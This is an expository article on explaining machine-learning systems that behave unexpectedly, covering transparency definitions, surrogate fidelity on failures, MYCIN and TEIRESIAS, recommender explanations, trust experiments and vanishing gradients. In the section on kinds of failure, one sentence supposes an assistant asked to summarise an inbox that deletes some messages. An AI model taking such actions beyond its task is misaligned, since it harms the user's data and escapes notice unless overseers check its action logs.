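# Explaining machine-learning systems when they behave unexpectedly

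## What it means to explain unexpected behaviour

In machine learning, a computer derives rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Because nobody chose the derived rules individually, it is often unclear why a system gives a particular answer. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make such systems understandable. Most of their methods explain ordinary answers, such as why a filter sent an email to the spam folder or why a bank's program turned down a loan. But people tend to want explanations most when a system does something unexpected or never learns to work.

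### Models, training and explanations

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as the word "beagle". Researchers call the output a prediction, even when it concerns the present.

Training is the search for good parameter values. Developers collect examples together with the right answers, or labels, and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions lie from the labels. Over n examples the average loss is

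L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's prediction on example i, yᵢ for that example's label, and ℓ for the penalty on the gap between the two. Most training programs lower the loss in small steps. At each step the program works out how steeply the loss slopes at the current parameters and moves them downhill:

new θ = θ − η × (slope of L at θ)

The number η, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. Training converges when the loss settles at a stable, low value.

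Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the loss L = θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. The slope at any point equals θ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − η). With η = 0.1, θ shrinks by a tenth at each step and approaches zero. With η = 2.5, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so θ changes sign, moves further from zero, and the loss grows without limit. Someone watching only the loss could tell that training had failed but not why, because corrupted data or a programming mistake can produce much the same curve. The rising loss is a symptom, and the root cause is the learning rate, since a smaller one would have prevented the failure. Training can also converge but produce a model that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

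*Explainable Software Analytics* (Dam, Tran and Ghose, 2018) defines a model as explainable to the degree that a human observer can understand the reasons behind its decisions. According to the paper, developers can either make the whole decision process comprehensible or explain each decision separately. Explanations of individual decisions are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. One common type is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For images, these scores are often drawn as a heat map. Another type is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people can read.

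### Two one-line requirements

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles and tabulated more than thirty notions connected with explainability. Their entry for transparency is unusually demanding because it requires a method to explain how the system works "even when it behaves unexpectedly". A description of the system's routine operation is therefore not enough, since the method must also work when the system's behaviour contradicts a person's understanding of it.

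*Justification vs. Transparency* (2023) credits the first half of the wording, explaining how the system works, to Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff. They listed the aims of explanations in recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. The condition about unexpected behaviour is harder to trace. Vilone and Longo cite twelve works for the entry, and at least one, by Dam and colleagues, defines transparency without that condition.

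A separate entry defines diagnosis as a method's capacity to inspect a training process that fails to converge or does not perform acceptably. This definition clearly comes from *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which uses almost the same words to describe one of three ways interactive visualisation can help machine-learning experts.

The first job is understanding, which means finding out why models behave as they do and why they differ from one another. For example, a diagram of a small neural network that sorts points in a head scan into brain and non-brain showed that the network had rejected one point mainly because of its position. The second job is diagnosis, in which an expert tries to find out why training went badly. The third is refinement, in which the expert uses what they have learned to try to improve the model. In one case,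 a user picked 43 training samples by looking at a map of the data, and the classifier trained on them reached an accuracy of 97.43%.

Liu and colleagues saw these jobs as following on from each other, since experts usually want to refine a model once they have seen how it behaves and where it falls short. They also thought diagnostic tools were at an early stage. Apart from a few early efforts such as CNNVis, a system for inspecting image-recognition networks, most tools were for analysing the prediction scores of finished classifiers. Liu and colleagues pointed out that an expert often cannot tell why a training run went wrong from the final results or a single snapshot of the model. In the bowl example, a single reading of θ does not show that it is bouncing from side to side.

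Vilone and Longo cite this paper in separate entries for understandability, diagnosis and refinement, which obscures the sequence connecting the three. They also merge diagnosis with "scrutability", an odd pairing because in research on recommender systems, scrutability means that users can correct the system's assumptions about them. A shopper can do this by telling a website that she dislikes horror films, without inspecting a training run.

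The larger problem is that both entries are single sentences with no test attached. They don't specify whose expectations count, how many surprising cases a method must handle, or what it must get right about each. Someone could present three heat maps from a new method and claim transparency in this sense, and nothing in the entry would contradict the claim. Vilone and Longo themselves conclude that scholars do not agree on what an explanation is. Three years earlier, *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) had asked that explanations be faithful, meaning that they convey a true understanding without hiding important details, and had called the design of practical tests for this an open problem.

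Even if an explanation removes a person's surprise, that is weak evidence that it is true. The table lists this effect as "cognitive relief", the degree to which an explanation reduces the clash between an event and a person's beliefs. Weller retells an experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. 60% of people let them in when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. An empty explanation of a machine's odd behaviour might work just as well. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) mentions a similar case, in which animations that only simulated transparency made users overconfident in systems that erred.

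### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided transparency differently, by which part of the system a person understands. A model is simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, as when one branch of a decision tree represents patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton noted that deep neural networks had no such guarantee.

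These are properties of a model or of the procedure that trains it, whereas Vilone and Longo describe properties of an explanation method. None of them is defined in terms of surprise. Simulatability would cover unexpected behaviour automatically, because a person who can compute every output by hand can trace the strange ones as well as the ordinary ones. But few models are simulatable. Lipton observed that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

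Decomposability protects against wrong explanations less than it seems to. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A weight that seems to explain a strange prediction may only reflect which other inputs were included.

Algorithmic transparency is the closest thing to diagnosis, but it is a guarantee available before training starts, whereas diagnosis investigates a run that has already failed. For the bowl above, a line of algebra proves that training will converge at any learning rate between 0 and 2. Diagnosis matters most for models that have no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by Lipton's three senses, though it calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

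### Why a failure needs a different kind of explanation

Someone surprised by a system usually wants to know why it did one thing instead of what they expected. Dam and colleagues set out four versions of the why-question, using programs that predict defects and delays in software projects. The plain version is "why is file A defective?" The other three contain a contrast: why A is defective rather than clean, why A is defective while B is clean, and why a program now classifies an issue as delayed when it did not do so three days ago. Dam and colleagues argue that contrastive answers are often easier to produce, because they need to cover only the difference between two cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also concludes, from work in philosophy and the social sciences, that why-questions about a model's behaviour call for contrastive answers. It adds that most methods then available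 gave, at best, explanations that were reliable for one case and misleading about the model as a whole.

The contrast also exposes a weak explanation. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a beagle "cat", and a heat map highlights the ears. The ears alone don't explain the error, because the model has correctly labelled thousands of other beagles with similar ears. An explanation has to identify how this photograph differs from those. For a training run, the useful contrast is usually with an earlier moment or a similar run that worked. For example, one might ask why the loss fell for 10,000 steps and then climbed.

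The cause of unexpected behaviour often lies outside the input, for example in a batch of wrong labels or a bug in the code that prepared the data. Feature attribution cannot identify such causes because it only divides responsibility among the parts of the input. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. An attribution score could correctly show that asthma had lowered the prediction, but not that asthma patients had died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. To find that out, someone had to ask how the hospital came to have such data.

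*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) compares two ways of understanding a light switch. Functional understanding is knowing that flipping the switch turns on the bulb. Structural understanding includes the circuit, the current and the filament. Either is enough while the light works. When it fails, someone with only functional understanding knows that something is wrong, while someone with structural understanding can check the filament and the wiring. Many explanations of models are functional in this sense. They describe which inputs lead to which outputs in normal operation, so they are little help when the model fails.

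Vilone and Longo collect types of explanation from the older literature on intelligent systems, including one that traces the cause of a fault and its solution, and another that explains predictions so that people and systems can work together better. These types need different content. If a model classifies an animal as a bird because of its colour, an explanation for an ordinary user can leave out the background, which the model processed but which didn't affect the answer. An engineer looking for a fault may need the background included.

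They also call for different tests. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats a method as explainable to a particular user if that user can anticipate the trained model's predictions. By that standard, every surprise is slight evidence that the user's explanation was inadequate, and a good explanation of the surprise should help the user anticipate the next one. Dam and colleagues mention a test better suited to failures, in which researchers give people an explanation, an input and the model's output, and ask how they would change the model to get the output they want. Someone who has only a reassuring explanation will probably do badly on this test.

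### High fidelity can hide every failure

The rarity of errors causes a further difficulty. Researchers commonly judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong. A surrogate that always gives the correct answer would have 99% fidelity but reproduce none of the model's errors.

| Inputs | Number | Surrogate agrees with model | Fidelity |
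|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Model is right | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| Model is wrong | 100 | 0 | 0% |

A fidelity of 99% looks excellent, and yet the surrogate reproduces none of the failures. Anyone who studied it to learn why the model errs would learn nothing, because the surrogate does not err. So it pays to keep two numbers apart. Fidelity on all inputs is the overall share of matching outputs. Fidelity on failures is the share of the model's failures on which the surrogate gives the same wrong output. If e is the model's error rate, then

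fidelity on all inputs = (1 − e) × fidelity where the model is right + e × fidelity on failures

If the model fails on 1% of inputs (e = 0.01), fidelity on those failures can contribute at most one percentage point to overall fidelity. The problem gets worse as models improve. A surrogate that always gives the correct answer has overall fidelity equal to the model's accuracy, so it would score 99.9% on a model that is right 99.9% of the time, even though it reproduces none of the model's errors.

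A surrogate that scores 99% can still be useful, because it might reproduce all 100 failures and disagree with the model only on 100 ordinary inputs. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether a surrogate reproduces the failures. To guarantee at least 90 of the 100, the score would have to be at least 99.9%, which allows no more than 10 disagreements in 10,000 inputs.

Correcting for chance does not help much. Vilone and Longo describe a method that replaces an ensemble, a group of models with combined outputs, with the single member most similar to it. The method uses three measures of similarity: plain agreement, κ and the Q-measure. κ corrects for how often two classifiers would agree by chance. If the example has two equally common classes and errors spread evenly between them, κ is 0.98, which still looks excellent. The Q-measure, which has been available for some time, can detect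 the problem because it depends on whether the two classifiers make their mistakes on the same inputs. For the always-correct surrogate, the standard formula gives zero divided by zero, since that surrogate makes no mistakes to compare. If it errs on just one input that the model gets right, Q drops to −1, the lowest possible value.

The always-correct surrogate is an extreme case, but real surrogates can come close to it. When a simple model is trained to imitate a mostly accurate one, capturing the main pattern improves its fidelity a lot, while capturing a scattered 1% improves it very little. Sokol and Flach warn more generally that the way post-hoc explainers work can lead to low-fidelity explanations. High fidelity on failures would not be enough either, since a surrogate could achieve it by storing a list of the 100 failures. It would also have to reproduce failures that were not used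 to build it. The calculation also assumes that somebody already knows which outputs are failures.

### Unexpected is not the same as wrong

Behaviour is unexpected relative to a person's beliefs, a written specification or a test. People around the same system hold different expectations, so behaviour that surprises a user may be routine to the developer. Weller distinguishes the developer who wants to debug the system, the user who wants a sense of what it might do in unforeseen circumstances, and the expert who audits it after something such as a crash.

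A correct output can surprise people. Dam and colleagues give the example of a program that flags code its developers believed was clean. The developers may be wrong, in which case the explanation teaches them something about their code. However, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) cites earlier evidence that transparency led people to question a system, and trust it less, even when it was correct.

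Errors can be predictable. Liu and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that a network misread because it closely resembled some of the 5s. Most people would forgive that mistake. Lipton contrasts such mistakes with errors on inputs that humans classify accurately, such as images with alterations too small for a person to see. He suggests that trust should depend on which examples a model gets right as well as on how many. Handing control to a model does no extra harm if it errs only where people also err, but if it errs where people do not, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge.

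Failures come in four kinds, some much easier to notice than others. A wrong output shows up as soon as someone compares it with the right answer. A right output that the model reached for a bad reason passes that comparison, so a model can score well on a test and still have many failures of this kind. A system that acts on its own can also do things outside its task. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might delete some of the messages. The summary may be flawless, so only a record of the assistant's actions would show the problem. Finally, a training run can fail to reach acceptable performance, even if the loss curve never looked alarming.

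Whether a model's behaviour counts as a failure can depend on how the model is used. The pneumonia model had found a real pattern, since patients with asthma did die less often under the care that the hospital was then giving. Its prediction was surprising but correct as a forecast of deaths under that care. Using it to decide whom to treat first would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that was keeping their death rate low.

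## Explanations for people surprised by a system, 1975 to 2018

Builders of expert systems faced the demand to explain surprising behaviour decades before Vilone and Longo included it in a definition. An expert system gives specialist advice by applying rules that its developers have collected from human experts. People wrote these rules one at a time, in terms a specialist would recognise, so a program could explain its advice to a puzzled user by displaying the rules it had applied.

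### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how its explanations worked. Each of MYCIN's rules had a premise, a conclusion and a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*.

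MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity, then tried to establish their premises by applying further rules or prompting the doctor for information. As it ran, it stored a "history tree" of every goal, every rule it had tried and the reason for each failure.

MYCIN drew its explanations from this tree. In one consultation it asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN moved up one level in the tree and displayed rule 037. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule would give evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moved up to the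 next goal, identifying the organism, and displayed the rule that depended on the family. HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor typed HOW to ask about the oxygen finding, MYCIN displayed another rule. When he asked about the staining test, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question he had answered.

Doctors could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. To explain why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program searched for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus. The only one it found required a round organism, and this organism was a rod. If a doctor misread the result and asked why MYCIN had not identified the organism as *E. coli* when it had, the program ignored the wording and showed how it had reached that conclusion.

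A wrong conclusion left the same kind of record as a right one, so these explanations were as faithful for failures as for successes. This is a big advantage over a surrogate, which can match a model almost everywhere and still miss its errors. However, the routines that wrote the answers relied on a built-in description of how the code that applied the rules worked. Programmers had written that description, and the routines did not read the code itself, so a bug in the code could have made an explanation false.

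### How TEIRESIAS traced a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

WHY and HOW left the user to find the mistake. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that guided an expert from a wrong conclusion back to its source. In the session he prints, dated 18 December 1975, MYCIN attributes a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas*, and he had expected two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, to be on the list. TEIRESIAS starts with the conclusion that should not be there:

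1. It displays rule 184, which produced *Pseudomonas*. The rule applies to gram-negative rods of unknown family that can live with or without oxygen. The expert considers the rule correct but thinks it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have known that the family was Enterobacteriaceae.
2. It displays the two rules that could have established the family and marks the condition on which each failed. One of them, for example, requires an infection caught in hospital. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied to this patient.
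3. That leaves a gap in the rules, so TEIRESIAS requests a new rule that would assign this patient's organism to the Enterobacteriaceae.

The expert types a rule based on the kind of infection and the site of the sample. TEIRESIAS compares it with the existing rules about families, most of which also include a condition on where the organism entered the body. It suggests adding that condition, and the expert agrees. TEIRESIAS then reruns the consultation with the doctor's earlier answers. Adding the one missing rule corrects all three errors. *Pseudomonas* disappears, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appear, because a second rule that depends on the family can now apply.

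The rerun is an intervention test, in which someone changes the suspected cause and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. If the missing family caused the wrong answer, supplying it should block rule 184, and it did. But Davis had planted the fault himself by deleting a rule, and the expert in the session appears as "Dr. Davis". The session therefore shows that the procedure can work, but it provides little evidence of how often a practising doctor would find a real fault with it. The rerun also covered only one patient, and a rule that helps with one patient can do harm with another.

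The method also assumed that the expert was right at every step, since TEIRESIAS had no other standard of correctness, and that the code that applied the rules was correct. If an expert rejected a result but could find no fault in the reasoning, TEIRESIAS let him record this only as a last resort.

TEIRESIAS relied on the expert to explain why a rule had failed. The later program described in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) relied less on the expert, because it used recorded justifications for the rules to construct possible explanations of the failure.

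### What a rule trace could not show

Davis reports that MYCIN's experts occasionally looked "in astonishment" at a rule that had been in the program for some time and seemed to make little sense. TEIRESIAS therefore required people to record why they had added or changed a rule. In the printed session, the expert wrote that the system had failed to realise that it could work out the family. This note describes a repair to the system and would not explain the rule's medical basis to a doctor who later doubted it.

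*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces the problem to the form of the rules, which link observations directly to conclusions and leave out the knowledge of disease that justifies them. A well-known example is MYCIN's rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug builds up in growing teeth and bones and can discolour the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, for instance when no other drug would save a child's life. Researchers who reused MYCIN's explanations in GUIDON, a teaching program, were surprised by how little students learned from them.

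Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same limit in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses only slightly higher than helpful ones. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked how it calculated a target that was "a little lower than I anticipated", which the program could answer by describing its calculation. Another asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not answer this, so Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

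The program could not have given that answer. Its code lowered the dose if the patient had too much calcium in the blood, and it worked without any record of why calcium mattered. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the advice program and record its reasoning. XPLAIN started with a model of causes and a set of general principles. The model included the fact that low potassium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's rhythm in the same dangerous way. One of the principles was that the dose should be lower if a patient has a condition that adds to the drug's harmful effect. XPLAIN searched the causal model for every condition that fitted the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step of the advice program for each.

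| | Old program, asked why it needs the calcium level | XPLAIN, asked why it needs the potassium level |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the answer | It is beginning therapy, which includes checking sensitivities, and calcium is one of them | Low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so it lowers the dose if potassium is low |
| Source of the answer | The program's current list of goals | The causal facts and the principle that produced the step |

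The difference matters most when a rule is wrong. Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that rules of thumb can give bad results in unusual cases or rest on a faulty rationale. For example, the old version of his own program treated thyroid problems and old age as conditions that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout later decided that this was a mistake, because they mainly weaken the kidneys, so the body clears the drug more slowly. A trace of the old program would accurately show that it had lowered the dose for a thyroid problem, but a doctor would need the causal claim behind that step to see that the reasoning was wrong.

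Even so, XPLAIN's justifications were only as good as its causal model. If someone had entered a false cause, XPLAIN would have written a bad step and a convincing justification for it. Swartout shows that XPLAIN's explanations contained more, but he does not test whether they helped doctors catch more errors.

### Surprise as the reason for asking

Explanations on demand help only if people ask for them. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) proposed that whether users agree with a system affects how they seek explanations. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed existing experiments and concluded that explanations matter to users when they perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to solve a problem. They also found that people are unlikely to use an explanation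 that takes too much effort to get.

This is a reason to design explanations for surprising cases, but a person who sees no anomaly may not ask for an explanation, so a plausible wrong answer can go unnoticed however good the explanation would have been. A system's design can make this worse. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Normality* that when a conversational program seems human, its minor errors seem more normal and users are less inclined to look for the cause. Their two experiments generally supported this.

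Earl Wiener observed crews when airlines introduced automated flight controls and found that they wanted to know what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. When the automation does something the crew did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* draws on a series of studies of pilots and cockpit automation and examines whether such cases are separate glitches or signs of deeper design problems.

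The crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya in 1994 shows how much can depend on understanding what an automated system is doing. During the approach, a pilot accidentally switched the aircraft into the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The crew kept trying to descend while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and hit the ground just short of the runway. The journalist David Learmount lists confusion about the autopilot's mode and poor knowledge of the automation among the causes. He also notes that the crew, already confused, had engaged the autopilot to try to recover the flight path.

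A MYCIN-style trace of the autopilot's logic would have helped that crew little. They needed to know immediately which mode was active and what the autopilot would do if they kept pushing the nose down. A pilot mainly needs to predict correctly what the system will do next, and does not have the months an investigator can spend working out why it acted as it did.

### What counts as an answer

Urszula Chajewska and Joseph Halpern examined the link between explanation and prior belief mathematically in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997). They started from two earlier definitions. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed going back to what a person believed before learning of the event E. A fact X that the person was not already sure of explains E if

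P(E | X) > P(E)

where P stands for those earlier beliefs. On this definition an event that the person was certain would happen has no explanation, since nothing can raise a probability of 1. Judea Pearl's approach instead looked for the most probable state of the world given that E had happened.

The most probable explanation of an event can differ from the one that would best account for it. Suppose your spam filter hides a message from a colleague, which you thought had a 1% chance of happening. The cause might be a recent update to the filter. You would have given that a probability of 5%, and it would raise the chance of losing the message to 10%. Or your colleague's address might be on a block list, which had a probability of only 0.1% but would make the loss certain. Now that the message is gone, the update is five times as probable as the block list (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, against 0.001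 × 1 = 0.001), although the block list would account for the loss far better if it were true.

Chajewska and Halpern found serious problems with both definitions and combined parts of them with a model of causes. The causal model is needed because a fact can make an event more probable without explaining it. For example, a falling barometer raises your estimate of the chance of a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm.

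Tim Miller drew on the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which he first circulated in 2017. Like Dam and colleagues, he treated why-questions as contrastive, and he added that people often leave the alternative unsaid. In his example, a program that classifies pictures of arthropods labels one "spider". Someone who expected "beetle" should hear that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. Octopuses also have eight arms, so someone who expected "octopus" should hear instead that the program classifies only arthropods.

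MYCIN's answer about streptococcus already had this form. The doctor named the alternative, and the program found the condition that had blocked it. When the person doesn't name an alternative, a program has to guess what they expected. If it guesses wrong, even a correct answer may leave them just as puzzled.

### Understanding a recommendation and correcting it

Recommender systems raised these questions for people without expert knowledge. In *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007), Tintarev and Masthoff listed seven aims for explanations: transparency, scrutability (letting users correct the system), trust, effectiveness (helping people choose well), persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. These aims can conflict. For example, an explanation that leads someone to watch a film they then dislike is persuasive but not effective.

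Their example for transparency came from a 2002 article in the *Wall Street Journal* about TiVo, a video recorder that recorded programmes it predicted its owner would like. One owner's TiVo kept choosing programmes with gay themes, and he concluded that it had classified him as gay. He tried to correct it by recording war films and other "guy stuff", and it then began to offer him documentaries about the Third Reich.

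He had guessed, roughly correctly, that the recorder inferred his tastes from what he recorded, but he could not see which recordings had led to which choices, so his correction was crude. A list of the recordings behind each choice would have made the recorder more transparent, but he would still have had no way to remove a wrong inference. A button for removing it would have made the recorder more scrutable, even if he never learned where the inference came from. It therefore makes sense to keep the two aims separate, and a system that has to handle its mistakes needs both.

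### Experiments on understanding and correction

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then tested how well the participants understood the system. Explanations of why the system had done something improved understanding and trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though participants still performed adequately.

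That result seems to conflict with Miller's view, since "why not" answers are the contrastive kind. But the experimenters chose which explanations people saw, so a "why not" answer did not necessarily address anything a participant had expected. The study shows that "why" answers are a good default for teaching people how a system works, but it is weaker evidence about what helps someone who has just been surprised.

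In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested a program that sorted messages by topic and showed which words had influenced each decision. If a word had led to a mistake, the user could change that word's importance and see the effect. Participants with this version understood the system 52% better than those with a traditional one and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

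This method is close to what TEIRESIAS did with rules, but it applies to a system that learned from examples. A person can also change a word's weight and see whether the prediction changes as they expected, which is a small test of whether they have understood the cause. The method worked partly because the classifier was simple. It based its decisions on word weights, so the explanation left little out.

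### When explaining errors restores trust

Other experiments measured what people thought of a system after it had failed. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased the students' trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

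This could happen because learning that a shadow can look like a person makes a mistake seem reasonable without showing how often the aid makes such mistakes. To judge that, people need its error rate, or at least a way to recognise the slides on which it is likely to fail.

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports a field experiment in an online course where students graded one another's work. An algorithm adjusted the grades, and students saw one of three levels of detail about the process. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had received an explanation of how it worked. This benefit disappeared when they also got the most detailed information. For students whose grade matched their expectations, the level of detail did not affect trust.

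Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker studied the same question with the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It learned weights for 600 words from 6,249 diary-like entries and added them up to rate a text. Its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, so people often had reason to be surprised. One version showed only the overall rating. The other also coloured each word by its contribution, which revealed almost everything the model did.

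*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* started with interviews of 12 students. One, who had seen only the overall rating, thought the program was inaccurate and untrustworthy. When she saw the coloured words, she worked out that the program had counted "best friend" as positive, although she had written about her best friend being arrested. Another student had already formed a theory of how the program worked, and the colours made him doubt it.

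They then ran an experiment with 41 people. 23 saw only the program's overall rating, and the other 18 also saw the coloured words. Each person wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience, rated how positive or negative the text was, and rated the program's accuracy. The researchers measured violated expectations as the gap between a person's own rating of the text and the rating they thought the program had given it. Among people who saw only the overall rating, accuracy ratings fell as the gap grew, with a correlation of −0.90. Among those who also saw the coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18 and not statistically significant.

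The regression in the paper makes the pattern easier to see. If g is the gap, it predicts these accuracy ratings:

overall rating only: 6.99 − 1.74g

with coloured words: 5.59 − 0.68g

| Gap between the person's rating and the program's | Overall rating only | With coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The lines cross at a gap of about 1.3 points. Showing the words made the program seem less accurate below that gap and more accurate above it. The coloured-word group had 18 people, so the exact crossing point is not reliable, but the change in direction fits the interviews.

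Both groups used the same model, so the higher ratings from people with large gaps can't reflect better performance. The program had misjudged their writing, and seeing how it did so made them more forgiving. But the explanation was true, and the student who wrote about her friend's arrest learned from it that the program ignores context, which is a good reason not to rely on it for writing like hers. People can understand a failure without trusting the system less, so measuring only trust doesn't show whether they have drawn the right conclusion.

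The lower ratings from people with small gaps are also partly deserved. One participant wrote that he was "not thrilled", and the program counted "thrilled" as very positive. Other words could offset this error and leave the overall rating about right, in which case only the colours revealed it. Other doubts were mistaken. *Progressive Disclosure* reports that several people objected to the program treating "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research links frequent use of "I" with low mood. Without outside evidence, users could not tell a real flaw from a correct but unfamiliar pattern.

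That paper also describes an experiment in which 74 people used both versions. Beforehand they expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate, but afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again. Some found the colours distracting, and some kept dwelling on individual mistakes. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the simpler version gave as their reason a mistaken belief that it took the context of their writing into account, which the coloured words would have corrected.

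Springer and Whittaker suggest giving people a simple explanation first and more detail when they want it. That would reduce the distraction, and it fits Gregor and Benbasat's finding that people avoid explanations that take effort. But people decide whether to look further based on how surprised they are. Someone who is satisfied with the overall rating has little reason to open the details, even if they would show that the program was right by luck.

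## Explaining why a neural network fails to train, 1991 to 2018

Unlike MYCIN and the E-meter, whose surprising answers led people to ask questions, a network that fails to train may never give an answer worth asking about. Its developer sees a loss that stops falling too soon, climbs, or turns into an error code, and often changes a setting and tries again. The first good explanations of such failures were mathematical and concerned the slopes that gradient descent follows.

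### How the error signal vanishes

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by parameters called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes these slopes by starting from the error at the output and working back one layer at a time.

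Take a network with ten layers and one unit in each. If wₖ is the weight in layer k and f is the activation function, then

sₖ = wₖ × zₖ₋₁ and zₖ = f(sₖ)

where zₖ is the layer's output and z₀ is the input x. A small change in zₖ₋₁ changes zₖ by f′(sₖ) × wₖ times as much, where f′ is the slope of the activation function. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so the slope of the loss for the first weight is

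∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂z₁₀ × [f′(s₁₀) w₁₀] × [f′(s₉) w₉] × … × [f′(s₂) w₂] × f′(s₁) × x

Many early networks used the logistic sigmoid, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, ten layers therefore multiply the error signal by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, and the first weight hardly moves. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If each layer's factor (its weight times its slope) is larger than 1, the gradient explodes instead. Ten factors of 2 multiply the signal by 1,024, and gradient descent takes steps far too large to settle.

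Researchers first noticed the problem in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their activity at each step into the next. In the German diploma thesis *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) investigated why these networks took so long to learn to remember earlier inputs. One of his examples was a network that steers a vehicle through a maze and receives an error signal only at a dead end, long after the wrong turn. A recurrent network that reads 100 items is equivalent to an ordinary network with 101 layers that share the same weights, so the product above becomes very long.

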